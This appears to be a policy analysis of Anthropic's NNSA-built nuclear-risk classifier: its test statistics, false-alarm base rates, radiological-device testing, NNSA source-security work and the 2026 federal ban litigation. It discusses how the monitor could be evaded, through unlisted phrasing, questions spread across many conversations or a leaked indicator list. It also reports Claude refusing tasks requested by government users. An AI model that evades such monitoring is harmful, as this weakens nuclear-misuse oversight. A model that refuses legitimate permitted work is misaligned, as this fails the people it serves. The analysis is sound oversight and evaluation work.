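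NNSA controls the list of indicators, which isn't public, but wrote it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's engineers to work with it directly. If NNSA had kept the indicators secret, it would have had to build the classifier itself or find engineers at Anthropic with security clearances to do it. The drawback is that the list leaves out any indicator too secret to share.

In its account, Anthropic doesn't explain how the classifier works internally. One common method is to give a general-purpose language model the list as written instructions and ask it to label each conversation. Another is to train a smaller model on labeled examples, which is harder to update when the list changes but usually cheaper to run on many conversations.

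The test used more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company generated them to protect users' privacy. Real conversations would have made the test more realistic, but Anthropic would have had to give them to the government.

NNSA's check was the most valuable part of the process because it was the only step in which people with secret knowledge judged the classifier's work. It also revealed less than grading a model's answers would have. If NNSA agrees that a prompt is concerning, Anthropic learns that a weapons program might ask that question, but not what the right answer is. But if NNSA objected that an innocent-looking prompt should count as concerning, Anthropic would learn that the prompt's subject mattered, so NNSA presumably had to limit its comments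 to what the list already disclosed.

The test may not have been fully independent. Axios reports that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train the classifier and to test it, but Anthropic's account mentions them only as a test. A classifier trained on the test prompts will score higher on them than on new prompts. Even if Anthropic never trained on them, several rounds of revision could have fitted the classifier to these prompts, unless Anthropic wrote new ones for each round. Anthropic doesn't say whether it did.

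### What the scores imply

Anthropic reports that the classifier had a detection rate of 94.8%, produced no false positives, and labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It calls these results preliminary.

Axios first reported that the classifier had mislabeled 5.2% of benign conversations as harmful, then corrected its story to say that the classifier had mislabeled 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign. The classifier therefore misses about one weapons conversation in 19, a more serious error than wrongly flagging students and engineers.

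The shorter of Anthropic's two announcements gives only the overall accuracy, rounded to 96%. This is the least useful of the three figures, because it depends on how many concerning prompts were in the test. Anthropic doesn't give that number, but its other figures reveal it approximately. If all the errors were misses, the share of concerning prompts, *p*, multiplied by the miss rate must equal the overall error rate:

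*p* × (1 − 0.948) = 1 − 0.962

*p* = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

So about 73% of the prompts were concerning, which in a test of 300 means roughly 220 concerning prompts and 80 benign ones. For example, if a test had 230 concerning prompts and 86 benign ones, and the classifier missed 12 of the concerning ones, the results would match the published percentages exactly.

Accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and benign prompts. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have been right 73% of the time on this test. If half the prompts had been benign, Anthropic's classifier, unchanged, would have scored 97.4%. On real traffic, where very few users are trying to build a weapon, a classifier that never flagged anything would be more than 99% accurate.

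The classifier produced no false positives, but it was tested on only about 80 benign prompts. If the true false positive rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms in 80 benign prompts is (1 − *f*)⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3.7%. The result is therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a classifier that wrongly flags as many as one benign conversation in 27. There were too few examples to support Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

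The detection rate is more certain because it is based on more prompts. With 230 concerning prompts, the margin of error runs from about 91% to 97%.

Both calculations assume the prompts were a random sample of the conversations the classifier will process, but they weren't. Anthropic generated them from NNSA's examples and built the classifier from NNSA's list, so the test mostly shows whether the classifier learned NNSA's idea of a concerning conversation. A real proliferator might not write like the examples. Anthropic acknowledges that its artificial prompts were clear cases and real conversations are often ambiguous.

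It is also unclear how long the test items were, because Anthropic calls them prompts, queries and exchanges at different points. If most were single questions, the scores are little evidence of whether the classifier would catch a user who spreads a project over fifty innocent-sounding ones.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even a small false positive rate becomes a problem when real threats are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a million conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects and 100 of them are concerning. Suppose also that the classifier catches 94.8% of the concerning ones, as it did in the test, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

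It then catches about 95 of the 100 concerning conversations, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign ones, or about 10,000. Less than 1% of the flagged conversations would be concerning. Reviewing every flagged conversation, at five minutes each, would take about 840 hours.

The table keeps the other assumptions and changes only the false positive rate.

| Assumed false positive rate | False alarms | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
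|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | 95 | 0.3% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

The published test can't distinguish between any of these rows. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.01%, Anthropic would need to run about 30,000 benign conversations through the classifier with no false alarms.

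The number of concerning conversations is just as uncertain. If there were 1,000 in the million instead of 100, about 9% of the conversations flagged by a classifier with a 1% false positive rate would be concerning. Anthropic writes that nuclear conversations are rare on Claude, but it doesn't publish how many there are or what share are concerning.

The classifier is still useful. In the first example, it cuts the number of nuclear conversations a reviewer has to read to find a concerning one from 10,000 to about 106. That is a large improvement if a flag leads only to a closer look. If each flag instead led to a suspended account or a report to the police, about 10,000 false alarms for 95 real cases would be hard to defend.

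### Use on real conversations

Anthropic was already running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic at the time of the announcement. The company describes it as an experimental addition to its safeguards and doesn't say what percentage of traffic it covers, though Axios calls the amount limited.

Checking only some conversations lowers the overall detection rate. If Anthropic checked one conversation in ten, chosen at random, it would catch only about 9.5% of concerning conversations, even though the classifier flags 94.8% of those it checks. But someone with a serious project would probably come back many times, and over 20 concerning conversations, the chance of at least one flag would rise to about 86%. That figure assumes that the chance of a flag is independent from one conversation to the next, and it would be lower for a user who had found a way of writing that the classifier doesn't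 recognize.

Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic, but gives two examples instead of a detection rate or false positive rate.

The first is the classifier's false alarms over events in the Middle East, which another safeguard corrected. Anthropic doesn't name the events, but Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, two months before the announcement.

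These false alarms show that the true false positive rate is above zero and varies over time. They cluster in weeks when nuclear weapons are in the headlines, which is probably when reviewers are busiest, and a single average would hide this. The roughly 80 benign test prompts may have included few or no questions about current events.

Anthropic cleared the false alarms with a second step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. A step like this could solve most of the base-rate problem. If it cleared 99% of the 10,000 false alarms in the earlier example and wrongly cleared 5% of the 95 correct flags, about 100 false alarms and 90 correct flags would remain. A human reviewer would then find a real concern in nearly half of the remaining conversations, and the combined system would still catch 90% of the concerning ones.

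Anthropic hasn't published the real figures. In the second step, someone with a weapons project who asks about the same sites in the same week as everyone else could be wrongly cleared with them, because the summary covers the whole group. Anthropic reports that the summaries correctly identified harmless conversations, but doesn't say whether it checked for harmful ones cleared by mistake.

In the second example, the classifier successfully flagged deliberately concerning prompts that Anthropic's own red-teamers wrote during routine tests of Claude. Nobody had told them that the classifier was active. This is better evidence than the artificial test in one respect, because the testers weren't trying to make the classifier look good or to get around it. But Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts they wrote, or whether the classifier missed any. Professional testers may also write more openly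 alarming prompts than a careful proliferator would.

The only true positives Anthropic describes came from testers. Its announcement doesn't report that the classifier caught a member of the public trying to develop a weapon. That could be because nobody tried, Anthropic preferred not to publicize it, or the classifier missed the attempt. The announcement also doesn't explain what Anthropic would do if it caught someone, such as close the account or tell NNSA.

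Misses are very hard to count in real traffic. Reviewers can find false alarms by reading the flagged conversations, but to find misses they would have to read the unflagged ones. In the first example, only about 5 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations were concerning, so a reviewer would have to read about 190,000 of them to find one.

NNSA may already have the material for a better test. Its specialists spent a year questioning Claude, and any transcripts they kept would be more realistic than prompts that Anthropic generated from a few examples. NNSA could run a copy of the classifier on those transcripts inside a secure facility and tell Anthropic only the percentage flagged, which would reveal little about the secrets. The test would also show how much less effective the classifier is because it relies on a list that leaves out the most sensitive signs. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has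 announced such a test.

### What Anthropic has published since

Anthropic's later documents add little about the classifier. The November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 links to the classifier announcement, but its nuclear section gives no new scores and doesn't state whether the classifier was covering more of Claude's traffic than in August. The preceding section, on chemical weapons, does state that Anthropic monitors for chemical risks.

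The main safety policy that Anthropic adopted three months later doesn't require it to keep the nuclear classifier. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, has a table of dangerous capabilities and the protections planned for each. For chemical and biological weapons, the company promises to keep classifiers at least as robust as its earlier ones. The table has no entry for nuclear or radiological weapons, though it mentions weapons development as one field in which AI could speed up research dangerously.

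The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 likewise describes Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons, including rewards for people who find ways around them, but has no section on nuclear risk.

Anthropic still addresses nuclear and radiological threats in a separate compliance framework, which it published in December 2025 as required by a California law. The framework covers how the company assesses and reduces these threats, along with chemical and biological ones. The classifier may well still be running under that framework, but the 2026 system card doesn't show whether it is, how much traffic it covers, or whether NNSA has updated the list of indicators since 2025.

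Safeguards can be left off without anyone outside the company noticing, as happened with Anthropic's biological filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The filters were off for those chats, so their accuracy made no difference. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the lapse, but the episode shows how much outsiders depend on the company to disclose such failures. A similar gap in nuclear monitoring would be at least as hard to see from outside.

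NNSA, the obvious source of independent evidence, checked the labels, but the published scores and the account of how the classifier performed on real traffic come from Anthropic. Axios and FedScoop report the company's figures and add no independent measurement. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards work and in being a useful partner to the government. This doesn't mean the figures are false, and the company did volunteer the Middle East errors, but it is a reason to want the number of prompts in each category, the false positive rate on real traffic, and a test that someone else designed.

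### Sharing with other companies

Anthropic hoped the project would become a blueprint for other AI developers. It promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

The classifier may not be easy for other companies to copy. Anthropic offered to share "our approach" and unspecified "resources", which may not include the finished classifier. The indicators came from NNSA, so another company would probably need the agency's permission to use them, and Anthropic describes the blueprint as something developers would carry out with NNSA. A company would also have to decide how to review flagged conversations. Anthropic already had a system for summarizing them, which made the Middle East false alarms easier to handle.

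The list of indicators is also more likely to leak if more companies hold a copy. Someone who obtained it would know which subjects and details to avoid mentioning, and NNSA would have to replace indicators that every company had built into its systems.

And a company that publishes its model's weights could use the classifier only on its own chatbot, not on downloaded copies.

There is no public evidence that another company has adopted the classifier. Five months after Anthropic's announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) on nuclear security mentioned classifiers as one safeguard developers could apply and linked to Anthropic's post, but it didn't report that any other member was using one. It also described classifiers as a way to "flag keywords", which is much cruder than what Anthropic says it built.

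The Forum's other suggestions include removing certain information from models and limiting how much sensitive information about nuclear sites is public. It reports substantial uncertainty about which further measures are needed, and about whether the AI industry or the nuclear industry is better placed to take them.

The Forum's members may also have been working on a different problem. Its 2025 workshops focused on theft and sabotage because companies can study those threats without access to weapons secrets. Experts at the workshops worried, among other things, that AI could help someone deceive a nuclear site's staff. They also found it hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful in itself, rather than only when used against a particular facility.

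A classifier built from signs of weapons development could easily miss a forged email to a plant manager, so companies that want to guard against these threats would need a second set of indicators for site security. Plant operators, their regulators and NNSA know the most about site security. The Forum plans to develop tests of this kind that use no classified information.

OpenAI's misuse monitor has no nuclear category, which supports the same conclusion as the Forum's silence, though OpenAI could be running a separate nuclear classifier without saying so.

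Secrecy makes it hard to draw a firm conclusion from this. The Frontier Model Forum is cautious about publishing its nuclear work, and a company might prefer not to tell would-be proliferators that it is watching for them. The only news item on the Forum's nuclear workstream page is the August 2025 Axios story about Anthropic's classifier.

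## Testing for radiological dispersal devices

Anthropic's published classifier scores cover nuclear weapons, but NNSA's task also includes radiological dispersal devices such as dirty bombs. These require a different kind of test because the material is in everyday civilian use, most of the relevant information is public, and the radiation from an attack would probably kill few people.

### What counts as a radiological device

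The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines three kinds of device in its glossary. An improvised nuclear device is meant to produce a nuclear explosion. A radiological dispersal device spreads radioactive material "using conventional explosives or other means", so a dirty bomb, which uses explosives, is only one type. A radiation exposure device, such as a hidden radiation source, is meant to expose members of the public to radiation, which doesn't require spreading any material.

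According to the NRC, a nuclear bomb's explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb's. A nuclear bomb's radioactive cloud could spread over thousands of square miles, while a dirty bomb's radiation might reach a few blocks or miles. A hidden radioactive source might affect only the people who come near it, but they could fall ill before anyone thinks to look for radiation.

Official labels can blur these differences. The United Nations treaty on nuclear terrorism, which the IAEA glossary quotes, uses the word "device" for all three. The Congressional Research Service's *Dirty Bombs* (2011) counts dispersal devices among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the NRC calls a dirty bomb a weapon of "mass disruption" rather than mass destruction. If an AI company bases a single danger threshold for all CBRN weapons on mass deaths, a dirty bomb may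 never reach it.

Regulators also rank the radioactive sources themselves. The NRC's *Categories of radiation sources* lists five categories from an IAEA code of conduct. A Category 1 source that isn't managed safely would probably permanently injure someone who handled it for more than a few minutes, while a Category 5 source can't cause permanent injury. The NRC's own requirements define only Categories 1 and 2.

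The categories are based on injury to people close to a source, but most of the damage from a dirty bomb would probably be economic. Testers therefore couldn't use the categories alone to grade how serious a model's answer is.

### The likely harm, and the accident in Goiânia

The NRC says that most dispersal devices would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them seriously ill, and that the conventional explosive would do more harm. Radioactive material becomes less concentrated as it spreads, and many emergency responders already carry equipment that can detect it. An attack could still cause panic, contaminate property and require a long and expensive cleanup. The Department of Energy warns in its 2027 budget request that a single use of a nuclear or radiological device anywhere could cost billions of dollars.

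An accident in Goiânia, Brazil, which then had about a million people, gives some idea of what contamination can do to a city. A private clinic there moved around the end of 1985 and left behind a machine for treating cancer. In September 1987, two people who didn't know what the machine was removed its radioactive source for scrap and broke it open. A junkyard owner bought the remains and noticed the material glowing blue. Friends and relatives came to see it, and some took fragments home. This went on for five days, by which time several people were ill.

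The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) gives these figures:

| Consequence | Number |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 4 |
| People with radiation burns | 28 |
| People checked for contamination | about 112,000 |
| People found to be contaminated | 249 |
| Houses with significant contamination | 85 |
| People evacuated | 200 |
| Houses demolished | 7 |
| Radioactive waste | 3,500 cubic metres, or more than 275 truckloads |

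Screeners checked about one resident in nine and found contamination in roughly one of every 450 people they checked. Most of the screening took place at a stadium over two months, according to an article in the IAEA Bulletin. After an attack, a city would need to offer similar screening to large numbers of frightened but unharmed people.

Fear also made the cleanup more expensive. Under political and public pressure, Brazilian officials intervened at radiation levels about one-tenth of the lowest level at which international bodies recommended doing so. The IAEA attributes the large volume of waste to these strict limits. The cleanup lasted until March 1988.

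The Goiânia accident is an imperfect guide to an attack. People handled the material at home, and some rubbed it on their skin, so they received much higher doses than most people near a dirty bomb would. The number of deaths is therefore probably a worse guide to the effects of an attack than the amount of screening and cleanup. An attack in the center of a richer city could also cost far more than an accident in one of Goiânia's poorer districts.

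Nobody involved in the accident had any expertise or any plan to cause harm, which shows that a person can contaminate part of a city without learning anything from a chatbot. But knowledge would have helped the victims. Doctors didn't recognize the first symptoms as radiation sickness, and the authorities found out only after one of the victims suspected the capsule and took the remnants to the public health department. Today, someone in that position might ask a chatbot about the object, and a filter that blocked the answer could prolong the exposure.

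### How the testing problem differs

The law on nuclear secrets is much less of an obstacle here. Most medical and industrial sources don't contain special nuclear material, so ordinary facts about them aren't Restricted Data. Some information is still sensitive, such as intelligence about terrorist groups and details of security at particular sites. NNSA's studies of threat devices may also be secret. But a company could learn a great deal about its model without this information.

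Small groups and individuals are a more realistic concern with dispersal devices than with nuclear weapons, because they don't need a government's nuclear program to get radioactive material. The NRC and its partner states administer more than 22,000 licenses for such material, though the NRC says the vast majority of it would not be useful in a dispersal device. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Dirty Bombs* explains that getting the material is harder than building the bomb.

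This makes safeguards on public chatbots more relevant in one respect, because an individual with a vague plan is likely to use an ordinary commercial product, where the company could notice. A government could easily run its own open-weight model instead.

An AI model can add less to the risk if technical knowledge isn't the main obstacle. Suppose a group has a 5% chance of getting suitable material and, if it does, an 80% chance of carrying out an attack. Its overall chance is 4%. If an AI model raises the 80% to 90%, the overall chance rises only to 4.5%. If better security instead halves the chance of getting the material, the overall chance falls to 2%.

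The model would be more dangerous if it also helped the group get the material. If it raised the chance of getting it from 5% to 7.5%, the overall chance would be 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a test that covers only the device could miss the most important effect.

### Designing a radiological test

A company could write most of the answer key from public documents and ask radiation safety specialists to check it. Outside researchers could also look for mistakes in the key. The company could see exactly which answers its model got right, change the model or its safeguards, and run the test again. With a secret nuclear test, NNSA can give the company only general feedback.

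The company should still keep some of the questions private, because a well-organized set of tasks about attacks could help an attacker, and new models could learn published answers in training. A high score on questions drawn from government fact sheets would mainly show that the model had learned what the government wants people to know, so it would be no cause for alarm.

The more important measure is uplift, or how much a model adds to an ordinary internet search. For example, two groups of volunteers might write plans for a fictional attack, both using a search engine but only one also using a model. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing who used the model, giving up to 50 points for facts and 50 for planning.

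| | Facts | Planning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine only | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Search engine and model | 42 | 27 | 69 |
| Uplift | 2 | 12 | 14 |

In this invented example, nearly all the uplift is in planning. The volunteers could find the facts themselves, but the model helped them put tasks in order, notice what they had overlooked and correct mistakes. A multiple-choice quiz would have measured only factual knowledge and shown almost no uplift.

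Search engines now show AI summaries, which complicates the comparison. If the first group can read these summaries, the test measures what the new model adds to the AI that people already have. If the testers turn the summaries off, the test comes closer to measuring what AI adds in total. Both measurements are useful, but a company could make its model look safer by leaving the summaries on and not disclosing it.

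Help with planning is also likely to take more than one conversation, so a good test would give volunteers several days and let them use AI agents. The graders would need experience in radiation protection, explosives and policing. A weapons designer might judge the physics well but overlook where the police would probably discover the plot.

Testers who don't want volunteers to write attack plans could use a harmless substitute, such as organizing a city's radiation emergency drill, which also requires coordinating people, equipment and deadlines. They would first have to check that models that do well on the drill also give more help with attack plans, which would require running the dangerous test at least a few times.

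The grade should also reflect whether a model could help spread fear, since it could write convincing false reports of contamination even if it gave no useful technical advice. The same model might do a lot of good by calmly explaining how to stay safe, such as by repeating the NRC's advice to spend less time near radioactive material, move farther away and put shielding in between. A radiological test should therefore include ordinary safety questions and count every refusal to answer them as an error.

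### What companies and NNSA have published

The best public example of a separate radiological test is Amazon's uplift study by Gupta and colleagues, which found material uplift in its radiological scenario but not in its nuclear one. Averaging the two results could have hidden this difference.

Other developers have published less. OpenAI gave no separate score for the radiological questions in its o1 tests, and Anthropic publishes no results from NNSA's tests of Claude. A combined score can be misleading if most of the questions are nuclear. On a test with 90 nuclear questions and 10 radiological ones, a model that improved from 2 correct radiological answers to 9 would raise its total by only seven points.

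OpenAI may have different reasons for not tracking nuclear and radiological risk. Its 2025 standard for severe harm requires thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A nuclear explosion would easily meet that standard, but a typical dirty bomb might not. An attack that killed ten people and cost $5 billion, for example, would fall far short. OpenAI hasn't said that this is why it stopped tracking radiological risk.

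NNSA's mandate covers nuclear and radiological risk, and the Nuclear Threat Science program, which leads its AI assessments, studies both kinds of device. But the Department of Energy's 2027 request uses the phrase "adversary nuclear capabilities" to describe the program's framework for assessing AI. The request doesn't report a separate radiological test, though NNSA could have run one without mentioning it there.

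The classifier that NNSA and Anthropic built is also poor evidence of protection against dirty bombs, because it is designed to detect signs of nuclear weapons development. Someone planning to use a dirty bomb might hardly mention nuclear physics. Anthropic may still catch such a person, since a request for help with explosives should trigger its ordinary safeguards against violence.

### Securing the sources

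NNSA can reduce the danger more directly by removing radioactive sources or making them harder to steal. The Congressional Research Service calls radioactive material the "necessary ingredient" of a dispersal device. An attacker can't use a source that is in secure storage, even with help from a more capable AI model.

According to NNSA's *Office of Radiological Security (ORS)*, the office removes radioactive sources that their owners no longer need and replaces others with equipment that uses no radioactive material. Where a source has to stay, the office helps its owner and the police protect it against theft, cyberattacks and dishonest employees.

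The removals began in 1997. NNSA removed 68 devices in the United States in 2025, bringing the total to 800, according to its *Making America safer* (2026). It worked with 60 volunteer sites in 30 states in 2025. Planning a removal can take months or years.

A separate project, which began in 2015, helps hospitals and laboratories replace irradiators that contain cesium. Many use these machines to treat donated blood, which X-ray machines can also do. In 2018, Congress set a goal of removing every cesium blood irradiator in the country by the end of 2027. By the end of 2025, NNSA had eliminated 389 of 436 (89%), and it reports that 94% were either gone or under contract for removal. If both percentages use the same total, about 21 of the remaining machines were under contract and about 26 were not. Participation is voluntary, so the last few may be the hardest to remove.

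NNSA (2025) reported that its RadSecure 100 project also improved radiological security in 100 American communities, partly by replacing cesium irradiators with X-ray machines.

Some of the work takes place abroad. In May 2026, a team from Los Alamos removed a radioactive source from a disused cancer treatment machine in Guatemala, and the military flew the source to the United States for secure storage (NNSA, 2026). The clinic in Goiânia had left behind the same kind of hazard.

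For 2027, the Department of Energy plans to eliminate 700 unwanted sources, 600 of them in the United States, and to remove or replace 70 devices. It also plans to hold 15 exercises with state and local police and to demonstrate electron beams at three sites as an alternative to radioactive cobalt in industry. NNSA can check its progress by counting the sources it has removed, but Anthropic has no similar way to measure how many attacks its classifier has prevented.

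The department nevertheless asked Congress for less money for radiological security in 2027:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiological security | $246.0 million | $258.0 million | $193.1 million |
| Nuclear Threat Science, which includes AI testing | $148 million | $148 million | $200.1 million |

The department says Congress provided more than it had requested for 2026, and that it will use the extra money for projects in 2027. It says the lower amount is enough for all its planned priority work. That may be true for one year, but its projections stay below the 2026 level through 2031. They rise by exactly 2% a year, which looks more like a budgeting formula than an estimate of what the work will need.

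The Nuclear Threat Science figures cover much more than AI testing, so the table doesn't show that NNSA is moving money from source security to AI. Source security and AI testing could also support each other. If testers found that a model helped most with deceiving employees, the Office of Radiological Security could put more effort into training staff at the sites it protects. The office and the AI testers belong to different branches of NNSA, so someone would have to make sure the results reached the office.

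## The 2026 order to stop using Anthropic's models

Anthropic voluntarily let NNSA test Claude. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and NNSA halted work with the company within days. The dispute behind the order was over how the military could use Claude and did not concern the model's knowledge of nuclear weapons.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

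Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, it asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

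According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company had never tested Claude for either use and wasn't confident it would work safely in autonomous warfare. Anthropic also thought existing surveillance law didn't account for how much data AI could analyze. The Pentagon had previously accepted both limits, and Anthropic offered to help it move to another supplier if it could no longer accept them.

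Pentagon officials argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a "veto power" over the Pentagon. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported a defense official's claim that Amodei, when asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile, said officials could call and work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to allow missile defense. If the official was right, the Pentagon had a serious objection, because the military might have only minutes to respond to a missile.

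On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. Trump announced his order on social media the next afternoon, shortly before the deadline. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

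### What the Energy Department and NNSA did

Trump allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War", his administration's name for the Defense Department. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had six months and most other agencies had to stop immediately. Salem described the phase-out as applying to agencies generally. NNSA, which maintains the military's warheads, could plausibly have claimed the six months to finish any tests already under way.

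NNSA acted much faster. In early March, it told its teams to "pause work" it funded that used Anthropic's models, and sent the company "stop-work" orders. A spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" and wanted technology that served the public interest and protected national security. The spokesperson gave no date for finishing the review and didn't mention the red-teaming or the classifier, although Salem cited the classifier in the article as part of NNSA's relationship with Anthropic.

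The stop-work orders suggest that NNSA had a contract or similar agreement with Anthropic and that work was in progress. Lin's account of the agencies' actions doesn't describe that work, which could have been helping with red-teaming, maintaining the classifier, or providing software for the laboratories. The orders are therefore firm evidence that some work with Anthropic was halted, but not that NNSA had been testing Claude in February and then stopped.

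### Laboratories using Claude

Two Energy Department laboratories were publicly known to use Claude. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* named Lawrence Livermore, one of the three weapons laboratories, and Lawrence Berkeley, which does civilian science. Livermore had made Claude available to its entire staff of about 10,000 in July 2025. Anthropic said this would support research on nuclear deterrence, energy and materials, among other subjects.

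Trump's order clearly covered this use. NNSA's instruction was narrower and applied only to work the agency funded. That would have included much of Livermore's work, but without the President's order, Berkeley's scientists could have been free to continue. There is no public account of whether both laboratories lost access, or when.

The laboratories could replace Claude for many ordinary tasks, since other companies sell similar models. Switching would still take time, because researchers who had built software around Claude would need to change that software and check that the new model gave equally good results.

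### NNSA testing Claude

Read literally, Trump's order covered testing too, because nobody can test a model without using it. He made no public exception for safety work.

The Pentagon's reasons for distrusting Anthropic don't justify stopping the tests. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned that the company might tamper with a model the military relied on. NNSA's testers don't rely on Claude's answers in that way. They check whether a member of the public could get dangerous information from it, and the public could still use Claude after the order. If officials suspected Anthropic of hiding something in its models, that was another reason to examine them.

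The order also conflicted with NSM-25, which was still in force and required NNSA to evaluate frontier models. But the memorandum's 30-day limit starts only when NNSA has a model, so under a ban the agency could stop testing a leading developer's models without missing a deadline.

Hegseth's ban on contractors also threatened NNSA's access to the computers it needed for the tests, even if the Energy Department wanted to continue them. Anthropic reached classified computing through Amazon's cloud business, which also works for the military. If Hegseth had enforced the ban as he announced it, Amazon would have had to choose between its military contracts and its business with Anthropic.

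Anthropic had less power to stop the testing. Lin found it undisputed that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is installed on the Pentagon's systems. If NNSA's arrangement was similar, its staff could have kept testing an installed copy without Anthropic's help, but they would have needed the company's cooperation to get the next model.

### Anthropic running the classifier

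The classifier runs on Anthropic's own service, so the order to federal agencies did not switch it off. Anthropic already had NNSA's list of nuclear risk indicators and could keep using it. Anthropic had earlier listed the classifier's development among its "past projects" with the Energy Department, which suggests that most of the joint work was finished before the dispute.

A break could still make the classifier less effective over time. Anthropic needs NNSA to tell it which new subjects or patterns of questions suggest weapons work. If the agency stopped updating its list of these, the classifier would still be based on what worried specialists in 2025. Neither side has said publicly whether updates stopped or whether NNSA asked Anthropic to return the list.

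A classifier that uses an old list is still better than no classifier. The arrangement also had an advantage over the classified tests, since NNSA had given Anthropic something it could use by itself.

### The California case

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March. It named the Energy Department and its secretary, Chris Wright, among the defendants, so the case covered NNSA's actions as well as the Pentagon's. The company argued that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and had given it no chance to respond before acting.

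On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the government's measures and restored the situation before Trump's announcement. Agencies could still end their work with Anthropic by any lawful means they had before. The injunction removed Trump's order as an obstacle to testing Claude, but it did not require NNSA to resume. It also could not restore the trust that testers and the company need to share sensitive information.

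On 27 August, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that orders by the Energy Department and seven other civilian agencies to stop using Claude were unlawful, as were the Pentagon's. Government lawyers had described the agencies' actions as "internal IT housekeeping", a choice among optional AI models. Lin rejected this because the agencies had said they were carrying out Trump's order, which she found was retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.

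Lin treated the Energy Department's action as final, although the department had spoken publicly of a review and NNSA had told its teams to pause. She did not find enough evidence of a final decision at the Commerce Department, where several offices had also removed Anthropic's products. CAISI, which is part of Commerce, negotiates access to companies' models for both itself and the Energy Department.

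Lin found little support for the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic was dangerous. The claim rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned of possible "backdoors". The government later argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged new version, and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the Pentagon formally labeled Anthropic a risk, Michael had told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

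Anthropic lost its broader argument that Trump had no power to issue such an order. Lin ruled against the way the government had punished the company, but left agencies free to choose other suppliers. The ruling gives voluntary testing limited protection, because NNSA can't end it to punish a company for its opinions but could presumably end it because of cost or a change in priorities.

### The Pentagon's second label

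The California ruling did not settle the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic." Michael replied the next day that the company was still a supply chain risk to the Pentagon and its contractors (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under another law, and a separate court was still considering that decision.

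On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad.

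Lin had described a similar refusal in less alarming terms. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. NNSA could have the same problem if a safeguard meant to keep weapons information from the public also blocked a weapons engineer.

The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought it had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly, while the appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. The motive may affect how willing other companies are to cooperate on safety. If Lin is right, a company takes a risk by publicly admitting that its model is unfit for some military uses. On the majority's view, a company takes a risk by insisting on limits in a contract, but could still discuss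 its model's weaknesses openly. Trade associations told Lin that government contractors feared similar treatment.

The appeals court's decision keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems but does not revive Trump's order to the Energy Department. The decision could still affect the laboratories indirectly, because some of them do work for the military and their managers may find it simpler to avoid Claude altogether than to keep it out of those projects.

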